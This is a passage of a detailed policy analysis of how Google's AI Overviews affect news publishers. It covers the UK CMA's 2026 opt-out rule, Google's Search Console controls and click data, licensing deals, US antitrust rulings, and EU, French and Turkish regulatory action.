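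Google paid several small sites in its AI contribution pilot amounts equal to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. A site that got a quarter of its visits from Search and then lost 30% of those has lost 7.5% of its total visits. If every visit earns the same advertising revenue, the site has lost at least 75 times what a payment of that size would give it.

A fixed fee also covers less of the loss each year if traffic keeps falling. Suppose the first newspaper signs a multiyear deal for $720,000 a year, which covers its whole loss in the first year, and then loses another 30% of its remaining search visits. Its monthly search visits would have fallen from the original 10 million to 4.9 million, and it would need $1,224,000 a year to make up the difference. The fee would cover 59% of that in the second year.

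## Can a publisher leave Google's AI answers and stay in search?

A publisher that thinks Google's fee is too low can turn it down, but this puts pressure on Google only if Google then can't use the articles. Until the summer of 2026, Google could use a newspaper's report in an AI Overview even without a deal, and the newspaper could prevent this only by damaging its own search traffic.

Tying AI answers to Search keeps down the price Google pays publishers. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) on Google's use of publishers' content, one publisher estimated that losing all its organic traffic (mostly visits from unpaid search results) would cost it about £5 million a year. Suppose its articles are worth £200,000 a year to Google in AI answers (an invented figure). If the publisher can withhold them only by leaving Search, it has to give up £5 million to deny Google £200,000. Google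 knows it won't do that, so it has no reason to pay. If the publisher can withdraw from the AI answers only, and this costs it perhaps £50,000 in lost clicks, its threat to withdraw becomes believable and Google has a reason to offer something. The offer may still be small, because it depends on how much Google would lose without the articles.

### What the older controls could not do

A publisher can keep its pages out of Google's AI answers by blocking Googlebot in its robots.txt file or adding a noindex tag to individual pages, but both methods also remove the pages from Search. The CMA found in data from 13 news and press publishers that Google Search, including Discover, supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. It concluded that publishers had "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their pages.

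The nosnippet tag is less drastic. When a publisher adds it to a page's code, Google stops showing an extract under the headline. Google told the CMA that the tag also stops it from using the page to write AI Overviews. The article stays in the search results, but readers have only the headline to help them decide whether to click.

People often say that using nosnippet cuts a publisher's traffic by 45%. The CMA traces the figure to a Google blog post of 7 February 2019, *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*. Google had tested a display that showed less detail about publishers' articles, broadly like the one nosnippet produces, and traffic to the publishers fell by 45%. Google was arguing over a law that could limit how much it showed, so it had an interest in showing that extracts help newspapers. The figure may also be out of date, because it predates AI Overviews. With an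 AI answer at the top of the page, losing the extract might matter less, because fewer people read down to the links, or more, because a bare headline faces stronger competition. The CMA used the figure together with internal Google data, which the CMA blacked out.

Google-Extended, by contrast, does no harm in Search but leaves articles in the AI answers there. Several publishers also told the CMA that they couldn't tell which Google services it covered. It also didn't stop Google from using their articles to fine-tune the models inside Search, which means training them further for a narrower task.

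Google therefore offered no control that let a newspaper take its interest-rate report out of the AI Overview without changing the report's ordinary search result.

### From the proposal to the rule

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. This legal finding of entrenched market power allows the regulator to impose binding rules called conduct requirements, and on 28 January 2026 it proposed one for publishers. Google had already told the CMA that a control over grounding in AI answers was technically feasible.

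Two weeks later, Connal called finer controls a "huge engineering project" at the London conference. A huge project can still be feasible, but Google began testing a basic version less than four months later. Controls for individual pages required more work, and Google told the CMA that they would take nine months.

In a public response on 18 March, Google (2026) supported the goal of "promoting publisher choice and control" and said it was developing a way for sites to opt out specifically of the AI features in Search. The CMA later took this announcement as a sign that the controls would not be very burdensome to build.

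The CMA made its final decision on 3 June and gave its reasons in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). This was the first conduct requirement it had imposed on Google. In its press release, the CMA called the opt-out a "world first" that would give news organisations a stronger position when negotiating content deals.

### What Google now has to do

The CMA's binding *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out three groups of duties, on controls, transparency and attribution.

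Google has to give publishers controls to withhold their content from training and grounding, in Search and in products outside Search, such as Gemini. For grounding in Search, a publisher must be able to withhold a directory, such as the economics section of its site, or a single page. Google must not get around a refusal by obtaining that content elsewhere, for example by paying another company to crawl the site.

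The transparency duties require Google to explain how it uses publishers' content and to provide figures on how readers respond to it in AI answers. The CMA expects these figures to include impressions (how often a link appeared), clicks, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). It also expects Google to label visits from AI answers, so that a newspaper can check whether those readers stay, open a second article or subscribe, rather than rely on Google's claims about "higher quality clicks".

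The attribution duty is weaker. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach them. But Google may also consider the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources, which gives it several grounds for defending a small or distant link.

Google also must not penalise a publisher for opting out, for instance by moving its pages down the ordinary search results. Newspapers will find it hard to detect violations, because rankings change all the time and an editor can't see why articles drop after an opt-out. The CMA can demand Google's internal evidence, so enforcement depends mostly on how thoroughly the regulator investigates.

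The duties cover AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Der Spiegel can therefore keep its articles out of answers shown in the UK, but The Guardian can't use the rule to keep its articles out of answers shown in the US. The CMA did not limit the ban on penalties to the UK, because publishers might then fear that Google would demote them in other countries.

A separate CMA rule on fair ranking takes effect on 17 December 2026. According to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*, the rule bars Google from ranking a publisher differently because the publisher has opted out of AI features or has a commercial agreement with Google. A newspaper in the News AI pilot should therefore get no advantage in ordinary search results over one that refused to join.

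Most of the publisher duties came into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide the control for single pages. The requirement runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

### What the FT asked for

The FT announced its licensing agreement with Google two weeks after the consultation opened, but it still wanted the CMA to be tougher than the regulator had proposed. It had told the CMA earlier that an opt-out would be useful if Google designed AI features with little attribution or no way to reach the original article. The CMA records the FT's requests in footnotes, usually alongside those of other publishers.

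| The FT's request | The CMA's decision |
|---|---|
| Control over single pages | Accepted, with three extra months for Google |
| Control over fine-tuning in Search | Accepted |
| A stronger attribution duty | Clearer wording, but no minimum standard |
| Separate controls for training, grounding and fine-tuning | Refused |
| No use of withheld articles from open-source datasets | Refused |
| Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Refused |
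| Less than six months for Google to comply | Refused |
| An independent audit at the start | Refused, though the CMA can order one later |

The most important gain for publishers was control over fine-tuning, which the January proposal had left out. The FT and others had warned that Google could rely on fine-tuning if publishers withdrew from grounding. Google replied that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what the news is, and so doesn't produce a substitute for a newspaper's website. This has some merit, but the articles are still useful to Google even if no reader sees them, and a publisher that can't withhold them from fine-tuning can't charge for that use either.

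Google also warned that it uses the same models for ranking, so leaving a newspaper's articles out of fine-tuning might make Search worse at judging them. The CMA thought Google could manage this risk. Google later told the CMA it did not expect to need an additional control, and that it could exclude articles withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models that only write AI answers.

The refusal of separate controls matters more to the FT than to most newspapers, because its licences distinguish carefully between uses. Google-Extended is still a single control for both training and grounding outside Search. If the FT wants Gemini to quote today's articles but not be trained on them, it has to get Google to agree to that in a contract.

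The CMA's decision doesn't cover datasets of web pages copied by third parties. Publishers told the CMA that the legality of some of these datasets is disputed. The CMA answered that anyone can use them, and that its rule concerns what Google collects by crawling. A newspaper's old articles may therefore still end up in a Google model after it opts out, through a copy it never authorised.

### "Free-riding" and other objections

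One of Google's objections was to letting publishers control training and grounding separately outside Search. It told the CMA that this would create a "free-riding" problem, because publishers could allow grounding to keep their traffic but refuse the training that makes AI products possible.

This objection is hard to reconcile with Carter's evidence to the House of Lords. If a single newspaper adds as little to a model as her argument implies, its refusal does Google little harm. The objection makes more sense for publishers as a group, since a model would be worse if most of them refused. But that would mean their text is collectively valuable, which is what publishers say when they ask for payment. A newspaper that allows grounding also supplies the page on which Google bases its answer, so it is hardly free-riding. The CMA refused separate controls without adopting Google's argument,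 because it had seen no evidence that its own aims required them.

Google was more successful on attribution. The CMA's draft guidance would have required a clear route to any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it is inherently difficult to tell which sources do, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links to be safe. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and removed it.

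Yet Google's AI contribution pilot pays sites for content that "contributes significantly" to an answer, so Google must have some way to measure contribution, even though it has told a regulator that this is difficult. Google can reasonably say that a rough estimate is good enough for a monthly payment but not for a legal duty that applies to every answer. Still, a publisher that doubts its monthly figure could cite what Google told the regulator.

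Google said that controls for single pages would require it to crawl sites constantly and would give users an inconsistent service. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling and pointed out that Google already offers similar page-by-page settings, such as nosnippet. But the CMA conceded on accuracy figures, dropping its January proposal that Google publish measurements of how factual its AI answers are, because competitors would not have to do the same and nobody could compare the results.

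### One crawler or two

Many publishers instead wanted Googlebot split into two crawlers, one for ordinary search results and one for generative AI, so that a newspaper could block the AI crawler in robots.txt. The BBC, Guardian Media Group, Cloudflare and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the CMA that its proposed controls were a poor substitute. The CMA does not list the FT among them.

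A separate crawler for AI would appeal to newspapers because they could block it themselves, and their own server records would show which crawler had come and what it had taken. If they rely on a setting that Google operates, Google still collects the page for Search, and they have to trust the company not to use the copy for AI.

The CMA judged the two remedies comparably effective and chose the cheaper one. Its best argument is that even with two crawlers, Google would still have a full copy of the article from its search crawler, and somebody would have to check that it did not pass this copy to its AI systems.

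The argument about cost is less clear. Google called separation an extreme structural remedy and gave the CMA high cost estimates, which several respondents disputed because Google already runs more than one crawler. The CMA replied that Googlebot accounts for about half of all web crawling and Google's other crawlers for only a few per cent, so they are a poor guide to what a second crawler on Googlebot's scale would cost. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said the extra visits would make no material difference to their servers. The CMA answered that a small cost for each site adds up across the whole web.

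In the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”*, a team of competition scholars who broadly supported the CMA also warned that its chosen remedy, the opt-out, might not be workable and that Google might have to separate its crawlers after all.

### The switch in Search Console

Google began testing its new control on the day of the decision. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a switch in Search Console that lets a site owner choose whether the site can appear in AI features and help ground their answers. The switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover. A site that opts out gets no visits from these features, but Google says it does not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

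A publisher might want to stay in AI Overviews, which appear above links to its articles, but leave AI Mode. A single control doesn't allow that. DMG Media had warned the CMA that combining the two would let Google use the prominence of AI Overviews to keep publishers in both. The CMA decided that more controls would be more onerous for Google and could be too complicated for publishers to use well.

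At first only some British site owners had the switch, and they had to decide whether to use it without the most important information, which was how many people clicked through from AI answers. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) says the new reports showed impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates. Three days after the launch, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data* (Southern, 2026) pointed out that they did not include clicks. A newspaper might learn that links to its articles had appeared in AI answers 400,000 times in a month, but not whether people had clicked them 40,000 times or 400. It would probably want to stay if the number was 40,000, but would have little to lose by leaving if it was 400.

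The control was still in testing on 21 July, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026). On 31 August, Schwartz's *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (2026) reported that Google was extending the control and the reports worldwide. British law did not require the extension. Google may have wanted to prevent similar orders elsewhere, or may have found it cheaper to run one system, a possibility the CMA had raised in its decision.

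In October, Google added a control that lets publishers opt out of training. Under the CMA's rule, Google has to stop adding a publisher's articles to its models once the publisher opts out, but it does not have to remove those it added before.

Publishers seem to have been in no hurry to leave. On 10 November, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the Daily Mail and the product-review site Trusted Reviews were waiting for click figures before trying the control. Eight days earlier, Google had said it had nothing to announce about more data, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026).

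There appears to be no public count of the publishers that have opted out. Google has to give the CMA data on the use of each control in its compliance reports, which are due every six months in the first year. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version. Low take-up would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that publishers value their place in AI answers, are still studying the figures, or are afraid to leave.

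### Click data, two days before the deadline

On 1 December Google began adding clicks and click-through rates to the reports for sites worldwide. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) also describes "query groups", which show the topics people asked about but not their exact questions. Google said that many questions are unique and that showing them could compromise users' privacy.

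When Google announced the figures, it also said that 50% of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. That means about half do not, and the statistic gives a hobby site the same weight as a national newspaper.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't show whether AI answers have reduced a publisher's readership. Suppose a site gets three clicks per hundred impressions in AI answers and two per hundred in Search overall. It belongs to Google's successful half. But if the questions that now produce AI answers used to bring it five clicks per hundred, it has still lost readers.

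In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, the publishing consultant Steven Wilson-Beales (2026) examined the new data for a small group of sites on the day it came out. He acknowledges that they are not a fair sample of the web. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. AI features brought a noticeable minority of the typical site's clicks from Search, usually at a lower click-through rate than the site's overall one. In Discover the gap was wider, with AI features accounting for much of what users saw but a far smaller share of the clicks.

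He also found a problem with the figures. An AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, and Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on the box's headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, some articles will seem to do well in AI answers when readers were choosing a headline from the box, much as they did before AI Overviews.

A site that opts out may lose its place in Top Stories inside AI Overviews, according to a report that Wilson-Beales mentions but Google has not confirmed. For a newspaper with a breaking story, losing that place could matter more than losing a link beside a sentence of the summary.

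A publisher can use the new figures to estimate how many clicks it risks losing by leaving Google's AI features. If a newspaper got 50,000 clicks from those features last month, it would probably lose fewer than that, because some of those readers would find it in the ordinary results. To estimate the actual loss, it could withhold one section of its site from the AI features for a month and compare that section's total search visits with those of similar sections that stayed in. The duty to offer control by directory should make this test possible for any publisher with a well-organised site.

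### Leaving alone

A test like this would show what happens when one newspaper leaves, which may be quite different from what would happen if many did. The switch removes a newspaper's content from the AI answer, but the answer still appears on the page.

Suppose a newspaper would get 100,000 clicks a month from certain searches if Google showed no AI Overviews. With them, it gets 62,000, including 5,000 from links inside the answers. (The numbers are invented, but the fall matches the 38% that Agarwal and Sen measured.) If only this newspaper opts out, Google writes the answers from other sites' articles. The newspaper loses the 5,000 clicks and perhaps gets 1,000 back from readers who scroll down, which leaves it with 58,000, or 4,000 fewer than before. If every useful source opted out and Google could no longer write the answers, the newspaper would gain 38,000 clicks and be back at 100,000.

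A newspaper is in a stronger position when it has something nobody else has, as the FT does on the morning it publishes an investigation. By the afternoon, other sites will have rewritten the story, and Google can use their versions if those sites have not opted out. The ban on obtaining withheld content elsewhere covers the FT's article but presumably not a rival's account of the same facts.

Several respondents to the consultation also objected that publishers may feel unable to opt out, even if the rules allow it, because AI Overviews are so prominent and people rely on them so much. Google's own figures support this objection. In June it said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion. A publisher that opts out disappears from the AI answers that many of those people read first, while its competitors stay in them. Some of these respondents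 concluded that the CMA should move faster on fair terms, including payment.

The CMA did not really rebut this. It said the requirement would help correct the imbalance in bargaining power, acknowledged the publishers' concerns, and promised to bring forward further measures "if needed". Meanwhile, it will monitor how many publishers use the controls and whether they sign deals with Google, since more deals could mean that Google has a stronger reason to pay. But a publisher that feels unable to leave may also sign a deal, and at a lower price, so the CMA will also need to see what Google pays.

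## Do the deals help publishers, and could the law win them better terms?

A publisher that refuses an offer from Google usually gets nothing in the short run, and executives who have signed mostly defend their deals for that reason. Their critics worry more about what happens to the price of journalism when publishers accept such offers one at a time.

### The case for signing, and the replies to it

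The simplest argument for accepting a deal is the income. Google can base an AI Overview on a newspaper's reporting without paying, unless the newspaper opts out. A newspaper that turns down the fee may therefore lose readers and receive no money.

According to Brookings, publishers tend to make the mistake of seeking compensation only for lost search visits, when their articles also help to train and fine-tune models, supply facts and keep answers current. These other uses justify asking for more, but they don't give Google a reason to agree. The most Google would pay a publisher is what its articles are worth to Google, and the actual price depends on how well Google can manage without them.

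Publishers that sign deals also hope for a say in how AI products treat news. The FT's former chief executive gave this as a reason for the OpenAI deal, and Slade praised Google for being willing to listen. But the preferred sources feature, which Connal presented as a response to publishers' requests, also works for sites without an AI deal, so a publisher may get much of the same influence just by complaining. A contract could bring more, such as early access to a feature or data on how readers use it, but none of Google's partners appears to have described a feature that Google changed at its request.

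Google promises to credit its partners clearly and send readers to their articles, which may matter more than the fee to a newspaper that depends on new readers. Brookings reports that in the wider market for AI licences, publishers with deals at first got a much higher click-through rate from AI products than publishers without them. By the last quarter of 2025 that advantage had almost gone, as click-through rates from AI systems fell sixfold. Publishers without deals still had lower rates, though theirs had fallen by a smaller proportion. These figures are weak evidence about Google's own programme, which only began that December, but they suggest that a contract can't protect a publisher when people stop clicking on links in AI answers. In Britain, Google must now give every publisher reasonable attribution, with or without a deal.

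The last argument is that the deals set a precedent. Once Google has paid the FT, the Guardian and CNN, it can't easily claim that journalism in AI products is worth nothing. Slade wants payment for reporting to become normal, and a publisher that signs early can say it helped make that happen.

However, a precedent is of limited use to other publishers if they can't see the price. The best-known sums Google has paid under its AI programmes leaked from the contribution pilot, and few newspapers would want to start negotiating from the payments to the pilot's smallest sites. Brookings warns more generally that prices and contract terms set now will be hard to change once the industry treats them as normal, so a low price can also set a precedent.

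### What happens when publishers sign separately

The main argument against the deals is that they divide publishers. In an invented example, ten newspapers cover British politics, and Google can write good answers with articles from any six of them. Those answers are worth £30 million a year to Google. If the ten could negotiate together and get half of that, each would receive £1.5 million a year.

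If the newspapers negotiate separately, each knows that Google needs only six and that the other four may get nothing. Google can therefore offer each one £300,000, and a newspaper that holds out for £1.5 million risks being one of the four. Google then gets its six for £1.8 million instead of £15 million. Secrecy makes holding out riskier, because no newspaper knows how many rivals have already signed.

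The newspapers can't simply agree to wait, because competition law generally forbids competitors to fix a price among themselves. Brookings therefore wants legislators to intervene, citing bargaining laws in Australia and Canada and collective licensing in music. It favours a statutory licence with set rates, which publishers could opt out of to make their own deals. That option would matter to the FT, whose licences differ from one AI company to the next and always include Slade's Big Red Button. A local paper with no lawyer available to negotiate might prefer the standard rate.

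Even a united group would have less power than the example implies. Google already buys a news feed from AP and can use the websites of broadcasters that don't charge readers, so it could write some answers without any newspaper's help.

A second complaint is about who gets an offer. Brookings describes secret one-to-one deals as a market for publishers with national or global brands, especially those most capable of suing. Local newspapers, minority media and many outlets that don't publish in English are "effectively absent" from AI licensing. But they still lose readers, because an AI Overview about a town's school budget can keep someone on Google whether or not the local paper has a contract. Chartbeat found the steepest falls in search traffic at the smallest sites.

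Google's pilot includes local newsrooms, but that doesn't help newspapers Google has never approached. The contribution pilot's payments to small sites are also tiny compared with the traffic losses estimated earlier.

According to Brookings, publishers that accept today's terms as final may be giving up undecided legal claims worth much more than their fees. Brookings argues that copyright disputes treat the copying of articles for training as a single event, whereas a model draws on that training every time it writes a grounded answer. If a court accepted this argument, the damages could be far higher. This is a practical concern if, as Ponsford understands, Google's British contracts contain promises not to sue.

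How much such a promise costs depends on the chance of winning. Suppose a publisher has a claim worth £10 million if it succeeds, legal costs of £500,000, and a 20% chance of success. The claim is worth £1.5 million on average. A deal that pays £2 million in total and rules out the lawsuit is then only £500,000 better than suing. If the chance of winning falls to 5%, the claim is worth nothing after costs, and the same deal is worth the full £2 million. (A publisher that needs cash this year may sign in either case.)

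Google and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, but the Brookings commentary sharply criticises both companies, so any bias from the donations is hard to see. The commentary also draws on a report from a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so there is reason to expect the report to favour regulation.

### American courts

In the United States, the chance of winning an antitrust claim against Google fell during 2026. Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, dismissed three lawsuits by publishers and an education company. Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, so the dismissals are hard to attribute to a bias toward Google.

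The first decision came on 20 March. The owners of local news outlets in Arkansas and Mississippi had accused Google of monopolising search and online news, partly through its AI features, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026). Mehta found that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring these claims, and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news. *Publishers lose Google case, for now* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the owners of dozens of newspapers had joined the suit and that the harms they alleged included lost licensing fees. Dudley concluded that the result "doesn’t bode well" for publishers who hope courts will make competition fairer.

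Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter, sued Google in September 2025, and the online education company Chegg brought a similar case. According to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), they argued that Google was using its dominance in search to make publishers choose between giving it free material for AI answers and risking their visibility in the results. They said the AI answers then took away the visits that paid for the material.

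In one version of this, which lawyers call reciprocal dealing, a powerful company makes one exchange depend on another. Penske said Google would send visitors only to publishers that also supplied its AI. Google argued that it had coerced neither company and that neither had alleged the agreement such a claim requires, according to *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025). Google also argued that publishers are free to block indexing altogether and that it guarantees no level of referral traffic, PYMNTS reported.

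Mehta agreed, writing in his ruling of 30 September that the plaintiffs had described only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors if they made their content free. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) quotes this passage, including the line "But an expectation is not an agreement." He also wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", as quoted in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

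Rogerson and many others make the accusation central to the publishers' case, that Google broke an old bargain under which publishers let it use their pages and it sent them readers. Mehta answers that Google never made that bargain. A publisher with a signed licence does have an agreement with Google, but the publisher may also have promised not to sue.

Mehta dismissed the complaints before trial, so he did not decide whether AI Overviews harm publishers or whether publishers can realistically leave Search. The decision also does not affect copyright claims. According to PYMNTS, Mehta acknowledged the financial pressure on publishers but said antitrust law was no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology.

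If Penske had won at trial, a court could have ordered Google to stop requiring publishers to let it use their content in AI in order to appear in Search. It could also have awarded damages, which American antitrust law triples. A win would have given other publishers a much stronger threat in their own negotiations. They won't have that threat unless an appeals court revives Penske's legal theory or Congress changes the law.

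### The search remedies

The US government had already won its own case against Google, and for a time publishers could hope to benefit from the remedy. But Mehta found that Google had protected its search monopoly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine (Fortune, 2025). This harmed rival search engines and competition for users, and the case did not depend on what Google did with newspaper articles.

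In September 2025 Mehta declined to break up Google but gave competitors access to some of its search data. Googlebot kept collecting pages for both ordinary results and AI answers. A remedy separating these uses would have given American publishers a legal right to refuse AI use and stay in Search. They now have the switch in Search Console instead, but Google extended it to them voluntarily and could change it.

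Google said it would appeal against the finding that it had broken the law, and Fortune wrote that a final resolution might take until 2026 or 2027. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that in late July the two sides were still negotiating terms for the Technical Committee, the expert body helping to oversee the remedies. Among other points, they had yet to settle whether anyone could compel the committee's staff to testify.

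### The European Commission's case

Penske's suit failed because there was no agreement, but EU competition law does not require one when a dominant company imposes unfair terms on its own. The European Commission's case is therefore more promising for publishers than the American results suggest.

When the Commission opened the case in December 2025, it set out two concerns. Google might be imposing unfair terms on publishers, who can't refuse AI use of their content without risking their search traffic. It might also be giving itself access to their content that rival AI developers can't get. Those rivals could be harmed even if Google paid every newspaper in Europe.

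Google replied that the case risked stifling innovation in a very competitive market. It now has a better answer, which is that publishers can opt out of its AI features. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a questionnaire that the Commission sent to publishers in July 2026 to test that answer, with replies due by 28 August. The Commission asked whether publishers planned to use the opt-out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode.

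The replies could decide how much the opt-out helps Google, because usage figures alone can't show why publishers stay in. If publishers stay because they like the visits they get from AI answers, Google can argue that they have a real choice and have made it. If they stay because they fear disappearing from the top of the page, the opt-out has not solved the problem the Commission is investigating.

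Google launched its AI answers in France on 22 July 2026, much later than in most of Europe. On 29 October five French trade bodies announced a complaint to the Commission, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). They represent magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites, online services and digital marketing businesses. Their statement says that publishers depend on Google to reach readers while their articles feed features "likely to substitute for visits to their own sites". They have not published the complaint, and the statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence.

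French daily newspapers had already complained to the national regulator, as Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported on 11 August. Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026) says a press trade association wanted the regulator to force Google to pay for AI Overviews, echoing a July ruling against Meta, the owner of Facebook.

The Commission's case could end in binding changes to Google's conduct or a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Publishers would not receive the fine. They would gain more from an order on the terms Google may impose, or from a finding that Google broke the law, which they could use to claim damages in national courts. As of December 2026, the case is still open.

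### Turkey's order on economic value

Turkey has gone further on payment than either the EU or Britain. Its Competition Board adopted an interim order on 8 October 2026 and announced it on 2 November, together with a full investigation of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Under the order, Google must not discriminate among news publishers, must let them decide about AI use of their content without losing visibility elsewhere, and must offer terms that reflect the content's economic value (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*).

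Publishers in other countries are still asking for the last requirement. But the announcement gives no deadline, no technical method and no way to calculate economic value. As the example with four articles about interest rates shows, Google could choose a method that produces a small number and say it has complied.

The Turkish regulator's preliminary inquiry also examined whether Google's agreements with news publishers contain unfair terms, and whether Google treated publishers differently when it selected or licensed their content for AI answers. To answer either question properly, the regulator would have to read the contracts. That could let it compare what Google pays different publishers, even if the figures remain confidential.

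### What the CMA could do about payment

In Britain, the CMA can set rules for Google without finding any anti-competitive behaviour, so publishers don't need to prove that Google broke the law. So far the CMA has used this power to give publishers an opt-out, and has left the price to negotiation.

The CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), a blog post of 28 January, explained the delay. The regulator would wait 12 months to see the impact of its first measures before deciding whether to act on "fair and reasonable terms" for publishers' content. This is sensible enough, because if the ability to leave AI answers gives newspapers a believable threat, Google may offer decent prices without an order.

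The timetable doesn't fit this reasoning well. If the 12 months run from the January post, they end only eight weeks after most of the publisher duties took effect. That is before Google has to offer the control for single pages, and too soon for anyone to have learned much. If the 12 months run from the day the duties took effect, publishers must wait until December 2027 for a decision on whether to begin.

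By June the CMA sounded less patient. After Google announced in May that it would build AI further into Search, the CMA said it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? had asked it to speed up. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, who responded to its consultation, went further, proposing a mandatory licensing scheme. They argued that Google's superior bargaining power had undermined publishers' right under the EU's copyright directive to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. The British opt-out might fail in the same way, since a right to refuse gets a publisher a good price only if it can refuse without serious loss.

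Google can object that its competitors wouldn't face the same costs. It told the CMA that parts of the opt-out rule could place it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals", and a duty to pay would add to the difference. If Google had to pay for grounding and OpenAI did not, a publisher might receive money from Google but lose readers to OpenAI. But OpenAI doesn't control how most British readers find a newspaper's website.

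A fair-terms rule would give publishers a regulator to turn to when talks fail. The last resort under the law that created the CMA's powers is the final offer mechanism, which is available only after Google has broken such a rule and other enforcement has not worked. Google and the publisher each name a price, and the CMA has to choose one of the two. If a newspaper asks for £5 million and Google offers £100,000, the CMA picks whichever is less unreasonable, so each side has a reason to move towards a figure it can defend. The process would also give the CMA a reason to demand the usage data that publishers can't currently see.

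### Why more deals could mean two opposite things

Until then, the CMA will treat new deals as one sign that its rule is giving Google a reason to pay. Google also says that a market for licences is developing. If hundreds of publications sign without an order from a regulator, an order looks unnecessary.

Buttle's comparison with Showcase leads to the opposite reading, that Google pays just enough publishers to make a rule look unnecessary. On this view, a growing number of contracts shows that Google is worried about regulation, and the payments could shrink once regulation becomes less likely.

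The number of deals can't settle this, because deals should increase under either explanation whenever regulators become active. Google announced its pilot the day after the Commission opened its case, which fits both. Prices and contract terms would be better evidence. If the opt-out has strengthened publishers, those that sign after June 2026 should get more money for the same rights, or keep rights that earlier partners gave away. If Google mainly wants to prevent a rule, it should pay most where a decision is near and insist on promises not to sue. The CMA can demand these details from Google, but publishers and the public can't.

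The public evidence is mixed. The reported promises not to sue and the generous Showcase payments in Australia support Buttle. The CNN and Axios deals are harder for him to explain because they became public two weeks after Google defeated Penske in court, a win that reduced its legal risk in the United States. But they are only weak evidence against him, since Google had probably been negotiating for months before it knew the result.

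Their deals with Google have not stopped the FT and the Guardian's owner from pressing the CMA for a tougher rule. A smaller publisher that depends more on the fee may be less willing to do so.

### Threats to leave Google altogether

With the courts unhelpful and the regulators slow, some publishers have talked about threatening to block Googlebot, which they could do without anyone's permission and which would take their journalism out of Google entirely. Digiday's *Media Briefing* (2026) of 30 July described fresh calls to cut off access, but found that dependence on search still holds most publishers back.

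A newspaper that blocked Googlebot would typically lose its largest outside source of online visits within weeks, and might wait years for a better offer. Google could still write nearly the same answers from other newspapers' reports.

A joint departure would hurt Google much more, but it would be difficult to organise. Competition law is again a problem, since rivals that agree to boycott a customer or supplier may be breaking it. Each publisher would also have a strong reason to stay while the others left. Suppose ten newspapers each get a million visits a month from Google and all agree to leave. If only nine go, people searching for news will find the tenth, which might get three million visits instead of one. All ten can foresee this, so each has reason to doubt that the others will leave.

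The new switch has made leaving Google entirely even less attractive, because it gives publishers a milder option, and few have publicly taken even that. A subscription newspaper such as the FT could survive a break with Google better than most publishers, but it would still need another way to reach future subscribers.
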